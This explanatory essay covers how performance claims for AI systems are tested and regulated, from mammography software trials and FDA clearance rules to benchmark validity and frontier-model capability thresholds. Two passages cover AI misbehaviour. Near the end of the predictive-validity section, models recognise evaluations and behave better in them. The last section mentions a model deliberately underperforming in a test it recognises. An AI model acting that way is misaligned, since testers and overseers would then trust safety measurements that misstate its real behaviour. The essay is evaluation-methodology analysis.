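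A randomised trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't, so its result reflects how users act on the output. If researchers randomise patients, the same doctors may treat both groups and apply what they learn from the model to everyone, which would hide part of its effect. Randomising whole hospitals avoids this but gives far fewer independent units. In a stepped-wedge trial, hospitals start using the model at different times, in random order, until all of them have it.

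### Two generations of computer-aided mammography

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) programs for mammography in 1998. The early evidence came from laboratory studies of how often the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms. Few radiologists used CAD until 2002, when Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, raised its payments for it. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients, and CAD later cost more than $400 million a year.

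*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, all in ordinary American practice from 2003 to 2009. The study used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with breast cancer in the following year.

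Computer-aided detection (CAD) did not improve radiologists' performance. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Based on the confidence intervals, sensitivity with CAD was probably between 5 percentage points lower and 1 point higher than without it. Optimists had expected it to rise by about 20%.

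The study wasn't randomised, so facilities that bought CAD may have differed from those that didn't. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and other characteristics. They also left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, to allow for time to learn it, and the results didn't change. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. This is worrying, but most of these radiologists used CAD for nearly all their mammograms, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result.

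The number of false marks helps explain the failure. Even on the optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Following up just 1% of the false marks would mean investigating 20 to 40 of them for each extra cancer, so radiologists had to learn to dismiss nearly all of them. Radiologists may also have relied on CAD too much. In an earlier reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to report certain visible abnormalities when the program hadn't marked them. A laboratory test of which cancers the program marks can't measure either effect.

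Newer mammography software has much stronger evidence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A computer assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, so neither she nor the person taking the images could know which group she was in. The program Transpara scored the AI group's mammograms from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of them at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the mammogram without them.

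The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women, with a minimum of 3 cancers found per 1,000 in the AI group. The figure was 6.1, so the trial continued. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the detection and workload results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years for women who had no further screening.

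| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Mammogram readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

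Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. This is good evidence that the procedure improved detection while saving work, although the researchers counted readings, not hours.

The result for interval cancers is less certain, because only about 175 occurred among more than 100,000 women. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below the trial's preset non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior, but the trial didn't show that it reduced interval cancers.

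Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers. With 93 interval cancers, as in the control group, instead of about 82, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78%. Finding a slow-growing cancer that would not have caused symptoms within two years raises sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and early treatment may have helped many of those women. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

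MASAI supports a claim about a particular procedure. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre read them. The trial can't separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of deciding which mammograms need a second reader. It tested version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening in a Norwegian dataset, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version would probably do at least as well in a trial like MASAI, but nobody has shown this directly.

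### People who use language models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial that shows how far a model's own score can be from its users' results. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever source they would normally use at home.

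When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The gap was much smaller for choosing what to do, which the models got right 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%. The chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure. Users often left out important details, and they sometimes failed to recognise a correct suggestion from the model.

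The participants weren't ill, and a frightened person with real symptoms might give more detail or follow advice more readily. The percentages also shouldn't be applied to current chatbots, because the models tested date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, which could close much of the gap. The trial is still strong evidence that a high score on complete written cases doesn't establish that the public will get good advice.

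Doctors have had a similar problem. Sánchez's review included one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access to it would have gained about 16 points by submitting its answers unchanged. They may have distrusted the model, or asked it narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. GPT-4 appeared in 2023, so this trial is an even weaker guide to current products.

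The gap between test results and performance in use also matters for claims about danger. High scores on written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test raise the concern that a model could help an untrained person do harmful laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

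These percentages correspond to about four and five people. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 points lower with the models to 6 points higher, so the trial doesn't rule out that the models nearly doubled the completion rate. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives good evidence against a very large effect from models available in mid-2025, but not against a modest one. It can't support a claim that models from late 2026 are safe in this respect.

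### Programmers with AI tools

Software is an easier field for trials, because programmers do many separate tasks and researchers can randomise each one. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers allowed AI on a random selection. Because the tasks were defined beforehand, writing longer code or splitting one job into several with AI couldn't make the developers seem more productive, as it could in earlier studies that counted lines of code or completed changes.

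The developers' tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

The result applies to experts working on large, mature projects with strict standards, where a model has much less information about the code than they do. Before the study, fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor, its main AI tool. They reported their own working times, which the researchers could partially check against screen recordings. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which current models have long since overtaken.

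METR's attempt to repeat the experiment shows why a good design can stop working. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. METR (2026) adds in a progress report that developers withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work. In these data, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among developers from the first study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among newly recruited developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

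Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer withholds four-fifths of the tasks that AI would speed up from the experiment, those make up only a sixth of the tasks that remain, and the measured saving is about 8%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen the tasks. Time per task is also hard to measure when a developer works with several agents at once. If a developer supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour, each task could count as taking an hour or 20 minutes.

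METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, which is plausible, but the follow-up gives no reliable figure for the gain. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. Surveys cost little to run and can cover value, which matters when AI lets someone build a tool they would otherwise never have started. But people judge their own speed poorly, as in METR's earlier trial, where developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

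METR also compared benchmark scores with the judgement of software maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes this time. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

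Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Some broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and others fell short of the project's standards. The agents couldn't revise their work after comments, as a human programmer would, so they might have produced acceptable code with feedback. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the share of acceptable changes may be higher now. But a buyer can't treat a SWE-bench score as the share of tasks that will need no further human work.

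### Monitoring after deployment

Patients, equipment, users and software keep changing after a trial ends. This can change a model's performance, which researchers call drift, and a hospital or company can detect it only by continuing to measure it.

The quickest checks use the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a screening service reads 1,000 mammograms a week with software that should give the top score to a tenth of them. If 130 get the top score one week, the excess is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. The service would know within days that something had changed, such as a machine's settings, but not whether the software had become less accurate.

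Measuring accuracy takes much longer. The service would need about 140 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. At MASAI's rates, reaching that number would take more than four months of screening, followed by a two-year wait for interval cancers. Monitoring can therefore miss a serious decline for a long time when the outcome is rare or slow to appear.

A successful model can also appear to fail. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 patients will deteriorate without treatment, and doctors respond with a treatment that prevents half of those cases. Only 20 patients then deteriorate, so the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital lowers the model's predictions to match, doctors may stop treating patients who need treatment. One solution is to withhold the alerts for a small random group of patients, but this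 is hard to justify once a trial has shown that the alerts help.

Users can also change. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI, in which the share where doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so other changes could explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, AI would look more useful when compared with doctors who had become used to it and were now working without it than when compared with doctors who had never used it.

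Language model usage logs provide enormous amounts of evidence on a wide range of tasks, but METR warns that selection effects often make this evidence hard to interpret. A company can learn more by having experts check a random sample of the model's replies each month, and again whenever the developer changes the model.

### Predictive validity

Trials and monitoring are slow and expensive, so buyers would like a benchmark score to forecast how well a model will do in use. The degree to which it does so is its predictive validity. To measure it, researchers need a benchmark score and a later outcome for many models, such as the share of each model's code that maintainers accept. They fit a formula to some of the models, use it to predict the outcome for the others, and calculate:

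R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average outcome)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the formula does no better than predicting the average for every model.

Researchers rarely have outcomes for many models. With ten models, even a correlation of 0.8 between score and outcome would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. A high correlation can also mislead, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. If a spelling test and a test of legal drafting both improve with each generation of models, spelling scores will predict drafting scores across generations but may be useless for choosing between two models released in the same month.

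Two 2026 papers try to separate general progress from particular abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis, applies factor analysis to results from a public leaderboard of open models. Factor analysis, a method from psychology, explains the correlations between many scores by a few underlying quantities called factors. The dominant factor on this leaderboard mostly reflected model size. The thesis proposes a method that lets size influence abilities and abilities influence scores, and that allows for measurement error. This method predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than an existing one that assumes the scores have no such error.

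Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, studied more recent models, whose sizes developers seldom publish. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic" ones, such as GDPval, which stand in for paid work. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and it closely followed the models' release dates. The economic benchmarks didn't form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

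Zhu then left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. Predictions from each model's average score on those 11 had an R² of 0.77, and using three factors raised this to 0.81. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall. A single average captures most of the differences between models but leaves out some useful information. A buyer comparing models released at about the same time has more reason to look at the separate scores, because release date explains little of the difference between those models.

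Both papers predict benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. Zhu acknowledges that this leaves open whether any of these scores predict performance on real professional tasks. Answering that question requires data on outcomes in use, and the trials of chatbots, doctors and programmers each tested too few models to estimate how well scores predict those outcomes.

The inference from test to use also fails if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 5% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 1%, and more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong figure. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, against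 0.92 for people. Later that year, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of transcripts from one automated set of safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. Both figures describe models that are about a year old or more, and the second could understate recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is weaker evidence about behaviour in use, although recognition alone doesn't prove that a model behaves differently.

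## What regulators, journals and developers accept

No study removes every doubt about how a model will behave in use, so someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough to publish a paper, sell a device or release a model. The rules for this serve different purposes. Reporting rules cover what researchers should say about what they did, quality appraisals assess whether they did it well, and acceptance rules set how good the result must be for a particular purpose.

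Suppose researchers test a pneumothorax detector on 60 patients from the hospital that supplied its training images, find a sensitivity of 70% and describe every step. They have satisfied the reporting rule, but an appraiser would object to the small sample and the shared source. If they repeat the test on 2,000 patients at ten other hospitals and again find 70%, the study is good, but a hospital that wants to rule out pneumothorax should still reject the model because it misses three cases in ten. A hospital that only wants to move likely cases up the reading queue might accept it.

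### Checklists and appraisals

Medical journals often ask researchers to submit a completed reporting checklist with a paper. STARD-AI (2025), for diagnostic accuracy studies that involve AI, extends an older checklist with items such as how the researchers collected, labelled and split their data. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or a later outcome. Researchers who follow it report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and in important subgroups, and explain their sample size. Neither checklist sets a minimum score, so a paper that reports an AUC of 0.55 can still comply.

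REFORMS, which applies to machine learning in any science, also asks researchers to justify some of their choices, for example by explaining why they believe the test data are free of leakage. STREAM, the reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks a developer what evidence would have changed its conclusion. A developer that can't name any such evidence hasn't really tested its claim. But developers publish their own model reports, so no editor can send one back when details are missing.

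Appraisers use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge whether a prediction model study's results are likely to be biased. It has 16 questions about how researchers built the model and 18 about how they tested it, including whether enough participants had the outcome. Appraisers can reach a firm verdict only if the paper reports what they need, which is the main practical reason for having reporting checklists.

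Compliance has been patchy. The survey in REFORMS and Wang and colleagues' lupus review found that many prediction studies leave out eligibility criteria or calibration. Much of this work predates the AI versions of the checklists, so it can't show whether those versions have helped. Testing that would require comparing journals that enforce a checklist with similar journals that don't.

### Substantial equivalence and special controls

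The FDA must authorise most devices in this field before they can be sold. US law sorts medical devices into three classes (FDA, 2025). Class I devices only have to meet general rules. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", which the FDA writes for each type of device, and class III devices need full premarket approval.

The maker of a class II device usually submits a 510(k), which has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Roughly, the two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. This comparison alone could let standards drift. If each new device were one percentage point less sensitive than its predicate and still passed, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 85% in five generations.

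Special controls can prevent this by setting requirements independent of the predicate. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved these devices from class III to class II and listed their special controls. These require better reader performance, enough cases from important subgroups, and test methods that the maker sets in advance. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, also requires software that helps diagnose suspicious lesions to improve readers' performance.

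These rules are binding, but they set no minimum size for the improvement. A rise of 0.02 in AUC could satisfy the wording if the study were convincing, so FDA reviewers have to use their judgement. The label must also describe the patients, the users, the reading procedure, the compatible equipment and the situations in which the device may fail, so a buyer can find most parts of a specific performance claim there.

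The order names four uses: detecting breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays. It doesn't include polyps on CT colonography. For polyp detectors, the FDA only recommends such evidence, in non-binding guidance.

One commenter on the 2020 order wanted makers to collect data after sale as well. The FDA refused because it had nearly 20 years of experience with these devices and had received no reports of problems with them in the previous ten. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because if a radiologist and the software both miss a cancer, nothing has visibly malfunctioned and nobody is likely to file a report. Lehman and colleagues had already found that an earlier generation of mammography software brought no improvement in ordinary practice, which no accident report would have revealed. The FDA can still order surveillance of a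 particular device when certain legal conditions are met.

### Changes agreed in advance

If a maker retrains its model after clearance, the old test results no longer apply to the product. A significant change normally requires a new submission, but the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

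The plan has to include an acceptance rule. Suppose a manufacturer intends to retrain a polyp detector for a new brand of scanner, and the plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 85%. If the new version finds 89% of 400 polyps, the interval starts at about 86% and the manufacturer may release it. With only 100 polyps, the same sensitivity gives an interval that starts at about 83%, so the manufacturer has to keep the old version.

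Repeated updates weaken such a rule. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tries ten such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. A sound plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one.

The previous edition of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), says that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. It also says that if a maker departs from its change control plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it. When a later device uses a device with such a plan as its predicate, it is compared with the version that existed before any planned changes.

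In June 2026 the FDA wrote predetermined change control plans into a binding regulation for one type of device, software that takes measurements from radiology images. eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* requires test data independent of the development data and enough cases from important subgroups. The label must state that the device has a plan, list the device's versions and give its current performance. A hospital can then check whether it is running the version it validated.

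### The petition to exempt experienced makers

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, asked the FDA to let experienced companies sell some new products without a 510(k). The petition covered software for detection, diagnosis, triage (moving urgent scans up the queue), and detection and diagnosis combined. Under the proposal, a company with a clearance for triage software could sell further triage products, and one with a clearance for any of the other three types could sell new products of all three.

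Companies would still have had to meet the special controls, including the requirement to show that readers improve, but the FDA would no longer have checked the evidence before sale. In exchange, companies would have had to train users, provide more information and monitor their products. The FDA had to answer within 180 days, or the law would have treated the petition as granted. It refused the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline.

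Harrison.ai's case rests on what it calls an innovation gap. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the company's argument that makers often cut their products down to a few narrow tasks for the American market. The company justified treating detection and diagnosis software together by saying that their special controls are "largely aligned". Its reply to the refusal, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, describes software that evaluates more than 100 findings on a scan, while its own nine US clearances cover 13, and says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. Harrison.ai has a commercial interest in this argument, but the testing burden is real. If each of 100 findings needed a reader study with 8 readers and 134 cases, each read with and without the device, the total would be over 200,000 readings.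 Findings can share scans, which would reduce the total considerably, but rare findings would still need their own cases.

Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, quotes the FDA's 16-page letter at length. The agency's central point is that a clearance shows one device to be substantially equivalent to one predicate. It doesn't show that the maker is good at developing such devices, or that the same process would suit the next one. Three things in particular may not carry over from one use to another:

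- the expertise needed to understand how clinicians work and what could harm the patient
- the way of collecting a sample that is large enough and represents the target population
- the choice of reference standard

A company could do all of this well for breast cancer and badly for pneumothorax. For breast cancer, it can check the model's answers against biopsies and cancer registries. For pneumothorax, there is usually no tissue to examine, so it needs an expert panel or a CT scan. It also has to know that a model can identify pneumothorax from the chest drain used to treat it, which the company would not have learned from the mammography study.

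Devices can differ in their task as well as in the disease they target. A detection device marks places on an image that the radiologist may have overlooked, so testers have to decide how close a mark must be to the tumour to count as correct. A diagnostic device scores something suspicious that the radiologist has already picked out, so testers need to know whether the score separates cancers from harmless lumps. The FDA therefore rejected the idea that experience with one kind of device qualifies a maker for the other.

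The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice a change that made a device unsafe, which is one of the factors the FDA considers when it exempts a device. The FDA answered that radiologists often can't tell without a biopsy whether a mark on a mammogram is a true or false positive. A doubling of a device's false positives might therefore go unnoticed for months. The petition also gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's plan for monitoring its products. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency considered the exemption unlawful and against the public interest. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency had doubts about relying on monitoring after sale.

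The FDA looked at several years of 510(k)s under one product code for this kind of software and found that it had put every one of them on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had a clearance. The FDA takes this as evidence that experience doesn't guarantee good evidence, while Harrison.ai argues that it suggests the FDA's expectations need a closer look.

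The statistic can't settle the matter, because careless makers and unclear requirements would both produce holds. The two accounts of the letter also differ on which submissions the FDA counted. Carey says it counted 510(k)s that it had cleared, which would mean the makers eventually answered every objection, while Harrison.ai says it counted all those filed. It would help to know how often a hold led a maker to correct a serious fault, and how often it only produced more paperwork. It would also help to know how often makers drop findings from a product in response to the FDA's objections, but Harrison.ai points out that the agency doesn't systematically track this.

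Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) argued that radiology AI can fail silently, for example by missing a finding or delaying a diagnosis, and that surveillance after sale is too underdeveloped to replace review before sale. But it accepted that the petition had identified real problems. It wanted compulsory change control plans and a system through which both hospitals and vendors could report declining performance to the FDA.

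The American College of Radiology (2026) was less opposed and mostly set out conditions in case the FDA agreed. Its members worried that hospitals would have to check the products themselves without being paid for it, which small practices could hardly afford. The public would also lose the summaries the FDA publishes with each 510(k), which are the main public source of information about how these devices perform. The College proposed public summaries to replace them and a compulsory national registry of results.

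More radically, it also argued that the FDA could accept good standalone performance instead of proof that a device helps readers improve, if only people qualified to read scans unaided may use the device. Harrison.ai supports a similar proposal from another commenter, partly because reader studies are expensive and often differ from real practice.

That criticism of reader studies is fair, but standalone tests are even further from practice because they can't measure how readers respond to the marks. The radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study were qualified, and the software still didn't help them. The proposal is more convincing for a company that adds a finding to a product already shown to help readers, with the same display and about as many false marks. Even then, somebody would have to check that a hundred kinds of mark don't distract readers more than ten did.

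The FDA's strongest reasons for the refusal concern reference standards and invisible errors, which follow from how the evidence works and don't depend on the disputed statistic. But the refusal leaves comprehensive products expensive to test. The FDA suggested change control plans as a partial solution. Harrison.ai replies that a plan doesn't lower the standard of evidence, so each added finding would be as expensive to prove as before.

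### Practices for testing frontier models

No US agency applies an equivalent of the 510(k) to general-purpose models. NIST has published advice instead. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft covers how to define the aim of a test, choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, who may use as much or as little of it as they like. NIST AI 800-3 is the draft's statistical companion.

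NIST has since moved further towards tests that organisations design themselves. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a draft open for comment in August offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own aims. The method suits a buyer with an unusual use, but two organisations that follow it may produce results that can't be compared. NIST's programme of tests on hidden data gives more comparable results, and it is voluntary too, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

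Government institutes from several countries work on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus, which reflects many of the American institute's efforts, according to NIST (2026). In July 2026 the network published NAAIMES (2026), a practice document for people who run automated evaluations. It does not cover how to build a new evaluation, how to interpret the results, adversarial attempts to get past a model's safeguards, or the special problems of testing agents, for which it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other sources.

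Those limits are sensible for a technical document that many governments had to agree on. But an evaluator who followed every recommendation and obtained a score of 83% would still have no guidance on whether that score is good enough for a given use.

The European Union comes closer to a legal requirement. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models and adds further duties for the most capable models, including a duty to evaluate them. Companies must show that they comply, either through the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) or by other means.

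The Code's safety and security chapter calls for evaluations with internal validity (the result is correct for the test conditions), external validity (the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere) and reproducibility (others could obtain the same result). It also calls for serious efforts to elicit the model's capabilities and, with some exceptions, for independent outside evaluators. It doesn't specify a sample size or a passing score, so two companies could both claim external validity on very different evidence.

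| Rule or document | What it does | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US special controls for image analysers | Require proof that readers improve before sale | Yes |
| FDA guidance on clinical testing and change plans | Recommends ways to produce acceptable evidence | No |
| EU AI Act | Requires companies to evaluate the most capable models | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Describes one way to comply with the Act | No, though signatories commit to it |
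| NIST AI 800-2 | Recommends ways to run and report benchmark tests | No |
| NAAIMES practice document | Recommends ways to run automated evaluations | No |
| STREAM | Lists what a report on dangerous capabilities should contain | No |

### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

For frontier models, the developer often makes the decision that most resembles clearance. Several companies have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promised stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. To release a model without those safeguards, the developer has to claim that the model lacks those capabilities, which is harder to support than a claim that it has them.

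One confirmed success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with those prompts, tools and limits. The result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. Weak elicitation usually reduces the developer's sales by making a product look worse than it is, but in a test for danger it makes the model look safer than it is.

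Changing two harness settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3%, which shows how far a test can underestimate a model. If the games had measured a dangerous capability and the limit had been 30%, testers using the original harness would have declared the model well below the limit, even though a user could have raised its score above the limit by changing those two settings.

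A test for a dangerous capability can be treated like a diagnostic test, with elicitation as the main influence on its sensitivity. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has the capability. With weak elicitation, the test would detect it 60% of the time, and it never gives a false alarm. After a negative result, the chance that the model has the capability is:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

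If strong elicitation raised the test's sensitivity to 95%, the same negative result would leave only about a 1% chance that the model can reach the threshold. A reader told only that "the model did not reach the threshold" can't tell which case applies.

For good elicitation, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because a refusal hides what the model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards. They also need to give it suitable tools, time to use them and perhaps further training on the task. The model should get as many attempts as a real attacker could make. If it finds a working way into a computer system in 2% of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are easy in computing, where the attacker quickly learns whether one has worked, but each attempt could take weeks in a biology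 laboratory.

Even excellent elicitation becomes outdated, since users may find better prompts and build better tools after release. Testers can leave a safety margin, for example by acting when a model reaches half the dangerous score. A model might also deliberately do badly in a test it recognises, and a safety margin offers little protection against that.

Two developers handled this uncertainty differently in 2026. In August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capability. It judged its evidence too weak to claim that the capability was absent, but the statement wasn't a finding that Astra had it. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the critical level. Also in September, Anthropic judged its evidence strong enough to find that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns help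 with novel chemical or biological weapons.

Claims about cyber capability can also be tested more directly than claims about biological weapons. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI defined critical cyber capability roughly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Testers can check much of this by having a model attack a copy of a system and seeing whether the attack works. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps to produce a novel biological weapon by producing one. Developers have to rely on substitutes such as written questions, expert judgement and harmless laboratory work, each of which requires a further inference about the real task. Hong and colleagues' trial of novices doing standard laboratory tasks, for instance, provides little evidence about help with a novel weapon. A model that falls short of CB-2 might also still help someone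 make a known weapon.

In both cases the developer set the threshold and made the final judgement about its own model, whereas a maker of medical software has to persuade the FDA. Outside testers can make that judgement more credible, but only if they get a model without its usual safeguards, enough time to elicit its abilities, and permission to publish results the developer dislikes. If a report names the outside testers but doesn't describe this access, readers have little reason to trust a negative result.

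A developer's statement that it can't rule out a capability is informative to the public only if the developer has said in advance which results would rule the capability out and what it will do if it doesn't get them. Otherwise, the developer could avoid ever making a false claim of absence by always giving this answer, since no limited set of tests excludes every possibility. The same commitment would strengthen a claim that a model is below a threshold, because the developer could no longer choose its standard of proof after seeing the scores.
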